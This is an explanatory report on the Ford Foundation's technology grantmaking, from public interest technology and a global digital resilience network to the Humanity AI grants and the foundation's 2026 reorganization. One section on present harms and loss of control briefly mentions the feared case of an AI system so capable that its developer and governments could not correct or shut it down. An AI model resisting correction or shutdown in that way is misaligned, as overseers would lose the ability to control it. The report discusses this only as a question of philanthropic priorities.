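A single grant can cause the same difficulty. Ford approved $2 million in core support for New America's public interest technology program in August 2020 and added $250,000 in June 2022, according to the Ford Foundation's *New America Foundation dba New America*. The grant ran from July 2020 to June 2024. Counting by approval date puts $2 million in 2020 and nothing in 2021, while spreading the total evenly over the term puts about $560,000 in each year.

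The international figure is also ambiguous. If the $7 million is part of the $14 million, half of the regular budget went abroad. If it is separate, the program had $21 million a year. The first reading seems more natural, because Ford called the $14 million the annual budget of a program that works "in the United States and abroad," but the sheet is not clear enough to confirm it.

Ford gave away more than $600 million in 2019. About 2 percent of that total is $14 million, and $21 million is about 3.5 percent. Media policy had received around half of one percent in the 2000s, so the work's share of the foundation's giving had grown but was still small. The Catalyst Fund raised the share more while it lasted. Its yearly average and the $14 million together come to about 5 percent of the 2019 total.

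These may be the latest figures for the whole program. The web version of the sheet, the Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy*, still showed all of them in November 2025, nearly three years after the Catalyst Fund's stated period ended.

### A network for digital resilience

Ford's largest international commitment with a published amount came in October 2023, when it put $15 million into the new Global Network for Social Justice and Digital Resilience. The network gives grants to organizations in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East that help other civil society groups with technology. Ford launched it at a United Nations internet meeting in Kyoto (Beasley, 2023, *A Ford-backed network is helping civil society resist online threats*). The $15 million is about twice the international figure in the 2021 sheet, but it was seed money with no published end date, so it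 does not show that yearly spending had doubled.

The first ten grantees included Derechos Digitales in Chile and the Centre for Internet and Society in India. SocialTIC, in Mexico, helps journalists and human rights defenders, some of whom have found Pegasus spyware on their phones. Instituto Nupef, in Brazil, provides web services to groups in the Amazon that face violence and arson over land.

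Ford chose organizations based in these regions because advice from the North often does not fit local conditions. In Inside Philanthropy's *Ford Launches Global Network to Help Social Justice Groups Manage Risks*, Alberto Cerda Silva, a program officer at Ford, said that most people there use Android phones and that a whole community may share one phone or computer. Security instructions written for someone with their own iPhone are of little use there. Groups in these countries also have more experience with government internet shutdowns.

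A board of seven funders and specialists selects the grantees, and the New Venture Fund, a nonprofit that manages money for such projects, handles the donations. The board is independent of Ford, though McGlinchey has a seat on the network's steering committee. Ford was the only funder at the start, and Cerda Silva hoped others would follow.

### The Catalyst Fund and the question of results

Ford had more success attracting other funders to public interest technology at home. In 2019 it set up the Catalyst Fund from its reserves to invest alongside other foundations. According to InfluenceWatch's *Catalyst Fund*, Toomey said the announcement had helped bring in more than $150 million from foundations including Schmidt Futures and the Omidyar Network. InfluenceWatch belongs to the Capital Research Center, but the figure is Ford's own claim. Some of those foundations might have spent the money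 on technology anyway.

Michelle Shevin, who manages the Catalyst Fund, also helped found the pooled Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund. In May 2022 Ford approved $3 million over two years for the pooled fund, according to the foundation's *New Venture Fund* grant record.

There seems to be no published evaluation of Technology and Society as a whole. The closest thing to one is Bridgespan's *Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with two leaders of the Siegel Family Endowment, which has invested in the field alongside Ford for a decade. Katy Knight, its president, recalled a White House invitation in 2021 as a sign of how established the field had become. Her colleague Joshua Elder was less satisfied with the universities, which he said had worked together because grants were available for joint projects. He said this "wasn't sustainable" and now wants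 them to keep collaborating when no grants are available.

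## How AI entered the program, and the 2026 reorganization

AI entered Ford's technology grantmaking through concern about discrimination. In 2014, the civil rights groups and technologists that Ford had brought together published their principles for big data. They were concerned with software that sorts people, for example by choosing who sees a loan advertisement. Much of this software finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases, as most AI does, so the program needed no new reason to fund work on AI. Even so, the program's January 2021 strategy sheet mentions AI only briefly.

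Ford also helped pay for independent research. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from Ford and several other foundations. Technology companies employ many of the people able to examine AI systems, and foundation money lets some of them publish findings that an employer might block.

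In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, pledged a combined total of more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. US Vice President Kamala Harris announced the pledge during a visit to Britain for a summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. She argued that governments should also act on harms people already suffer, such as an elderly man losing his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm.

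### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is a larger commitment of the same kind. Ten foundations launched it in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years, as Almeida reported in *Ten Foundations Pledge $500M to Shape AI Around People, Not Profit* (2026). Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla had worked together since NetGain, and the Siegel Family Endowment had invested in public interest technology alongside Ford. The other six founders are the Doris Duke, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network. Mellon mainly funds the arts and humanities and Lumina funds education after high school, which helps explain why the coalition covers more than Ford's usual technology issues.

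If the coalition's ten foundations split the $500 million equally, Ford's share would be $50 million, or $10 million a year, not far below the Technology and Society program's entire 2021 budget of $14 million. But the foundations differ greatly in size, so Ford's actual share could be well above or below $50 million.

The coalition's pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026. The headline of the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes $10 million for an open call that had not yet started, so the fund awarded only $8 million that month:

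| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Civil rights and liberties in legislation and regulation |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Accountability and repair for digital and AI harms |
| Council on Foreign Relations, LEAD AI | $500,000 | Policy analysis and informed public discussion of AI |
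| DAIR | $500,000 | Research led by communities |
| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Art and technology that change how people remember |
| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Joint work by academics, civil society, industry and media |
| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Help for journalists around the world who report on AI |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance on AI for colleges, especially those with few resources |
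| TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding technology companies to account for their economic effects |
| AI Civics, led by Data & Society | $3 million | Ways for communities to influence how AI is built and used |

AI Civics received more than a third of the money. Data & Society, a New York research institute, will begin it by bringing people together in libraries across the United States, in partnership with the Digital Public Library of America.

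The recipients have very different ideas about how to change AI. The Partnership on AI works with technology companies, while TechEquity and AI Now put pressure on them from outside. The Council on Foreign Relations writes for policymakers, and DAIR wants to build knowledge and power among people who rarely meet policymakers. The fund gave each recipient the same amount and so avoided choosing between these approaches. That is reasonable for a first round, but it makes the fund's own strategy hard to determine.

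### The open call of September 2026

On September 10, Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million call to U.S.-based nonprofits. Projects must concern education, labor and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture. They can try to influence how AI is governed, build AI on a community's own terms, or challenge AI that does not serve the community. Beth Goldberg, the initiative's executive director, said it hoped to find collaborations that show a better future "with AI or without it."

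Projects must also be community-led. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* defines this to mean that the people most affected by the technology set the goals and drive the work, rather than only advise on it. For example, a teachers' union could apply for funding to negotiate rules for grading software, but a university that only wanted to survey teachers about the software probably could not. The initiative is looking for applicants who have never seen themselves as having a role in AI, much as Ford once wanted its fellowship with Mozilla to reach groups with no connection to technology.

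In its May announcement, Ford justified this approach by saying that the communities closest to AI's impact often have the clearest vision of a fairer future. This argument is most convincing where AI is already in use. Nurses can tell when a scheduling system sends too few people to a ward, and they may notice long before the company that sold it. They are less able to judge how a developer trained the underlying model, or what it might do in a setting nobody has tried. A few companies make the decisions about these models, and a local project can influence those decisions only indirectly, through purchasing, bargaining or law.

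Where a project relies on AI models, the call gives priority to open-source and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A community that runs such a model on its own machines is not subject to a company's prices or policy changes. However, a developer cannot recall open weights if someone finds a dangerous use for them. The grants are unlikely to add much to that danger if recipients use models that are already public.

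The open call is limited to the United States, although Technology and Society has long funded work abroad. Of the May grants, the Pulitzer Center's most clearly pays for work in other countries.

### Present harms and loss of control

In a Ford Foundation announcement in May, Lori McGlinchey, the program's director, said that people should "embed fundamental rights into the design, deployment, and governance of technology". The announcement cited Pew Research Center surveys in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 55 percent wanted more control over how it is used in their lives. The grant to the Center for Democracy and Technology continues Ford's older concern with discrimination, but work and public control are now at least as prominent.

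Public control in this sense concerns whether companies alone make the decisions or workers, students and legislators also take part. Researchers who worry about loss of control over AI fear a different problem, a system so capable that neither its developer nor a government could correct it or shut it down. None of the purposes announced for the May grants mentions this danger or other catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. The grants to the Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI are broad enough to cover such work but do not specify it.

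Ford has good reasons to concentrate on present harms. Someone who has wrongly lost a benefit can testify about it, and a court can order a remedy. Since the 1960s, Ford has supported civil rights lawyers who bring such cases. Much of the research on loss of control is technical and further from the foundation's past work. Other donors, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), already fund it, so an extra dollar from Ford may achieve more among groups those donors overlook.

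On the other hand, a catastrophe would also harm the people Ford wants to protect, probably more than others, because they have the least money and influence. A court can restore a benefit, but losing control of a very capable AI system may be irreversible. Ford's experience with coalitions and regulators would be useful here even if it never funded a technical laboratory. Laws that let outsiders inspect AI systems, or make developers pay for the damage they cause, would help against both kinds of harm. So the division of labor among donors is a better argument against Ford funding technical safety research than against Ford addressing catastrophic risk in its policy work.

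### Heather Gerken's strategy

Heather Gerken, a constitutional law scholar and former dean of Yale Law School, succeeded Darren Walker in the fall of 2025, shortly after Humanity AI began. On October 22, 2026, Gerken announced a strategy to protect what Ford calls the "preconditions for thriving democracies." It replaces the program areas that Walker set up in 2015 with seven new ones, which Lake lists as:

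- racial justice
- gender equality
- inclusive economies
- safety and justice
- information as a public good
- democratic governance and the rule of law
- global cooperation

None of them has technology in its name. Gerken called the plan "an evolution, not a revolution," and inequality remains part of it. The main change is that Ford now treats autocracy and inequality as problems that reinforce each other. Gerken told the Associated Press that everything else Ford cares about will "fall apart" without the rule of law and working elections (Pollard, *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more*, 2026).

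Technology policy partly supports this argument. Rules for AI do little if agencies do not enforce them or companies can ignore the courts. But Ford's grantees lost net neutrality after an ordinary change of president, and lost it again in an ordinary court case. Healthier democratic institutions might not have saved it, so groups that work on technology will still need their own funding to win such disputes.

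Gerken's spending so far has followed the new priorities. In 2026, Ford gave $80 million to nonprofits that work to protect election results, more than five times the annual technology budget it published in 2021. Gerken also used presidential funds to double the year's budget for immigration. A spokesperson estimated that the foundation would grant about $700 million in 2027, though new needs or growth in the endowment could raise the figure.

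In January 2027, Ford's staff will move into three temporary units, which will manage existing grants while they prepare new ones. The strategies for the seven new areas will follow in stages during the year. Gerken rejected a pause in grantmaking, telling the Associated Press that it "would be a sin at a moment like this." But some programs will end. Nick Turner, the executive vice president for programs, said it was too early to say which grantees would lose their funding.

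### Where the AI grants could go

"Information as a public good" is the most obvious place for at least part of the technology work. Luttig (2026), in *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America's Call*, describes its aim as an information and media environment that strengthens democracy. Luttig, a retired federal judge, was praising the plan and did not mention AI or technology. Grants on disinformation would fit that description well, and so would the Pulitzer Center's work with journalists.

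Much of the rest would fit better in other areas. A project on AI and jobs could belong to inclusive economies, one on predictive policing to safety and justice, and one on biased lending software to racial justice. Ford's network for digital resilience in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East could come under global cooperation. These possibilities are based on the names of the areas. Ford could also keep its technology specialists together and have them serve several areas.

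Dividing the work would have some advantages. A program officer who knows police departments may choose better grantees on predictive policing than a technology generalist, and Ford has placed technologists in its other grantmaking teams since 2016 for a similar reason. But work that belongs to no single area would be at risk. Hospitals, newspapers and activists all depend on shared open-source code, yet none of the seven areas has an obvious duty to maintain it. Public interest technology would also be at risk, because the people it trains could work on any of the seven subjects and each area could reasonably expect another to fund it.

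### Flexible money after BUILD

Technology groups also face a change in the kind of grant Ford offers. BUILD's long, flexible grants had supported 27 of Technology and Society's grantees. Ford committed a second $1 billion to BUILD in 2021 and expected those grants to run through 2026. In late October 2025, during his last week as president, Walker said there would be no third round, partly to leave Gerken free to decide what came next, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program*. The decision came about a year before the new strategy.

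The end of BUILD left some organizations unsure whom to ask for money. BUILD had never taken applications, because Ford's program teams picked recipients from their existing grantees. In Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over, but its influence isn't* (2025), the consultant Camille Emefa Acey asked, "Who do people call?" That is harder to answer now that the program teams are about to change.

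Ford replied in November 2026 by committing at least half of its annual program grantmaking budget to general operating support that lasts three to five years. From 2028 it will also set aside 5 percent of the program budget for strengthening institutions, which can mean better accounting, legal help or digital security. Ford calls this an eightfold increase, which implies that such dedicated funding now takes up roughly 0.6 percent. Some of the money will go to organizations that provide these services to groups Ford does not fund. Digital security specialists could benefit even if no program area adopts their work.

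If the program budget is close to the $700 million in grants expected for 2027, half would be about $350 million a year. BUILD averaged about $200 million a year over its first five years, so the new rule could provide considerably more flexible money. The figures are not fully comparable, because BUILD combined general support with money for strengthening grantee organizations, and Ford also gave general support outside BUILD.

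The rule applies to the budget as a whole. It guarantees no share to technology groups and does not determine the form of any single grant, as Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026) points out. Ford's November announcement gave no start date for the rule. NIRAS, a consultancy Ford hired to evaluate BUILD, found that some grantees had trouble sustaining their improvements after their first grant ended, especially without further Ford funding. A technology group whose BUILD grant ends in 2026 could face that difficulty before Ford has finished the strategies for its new areas.
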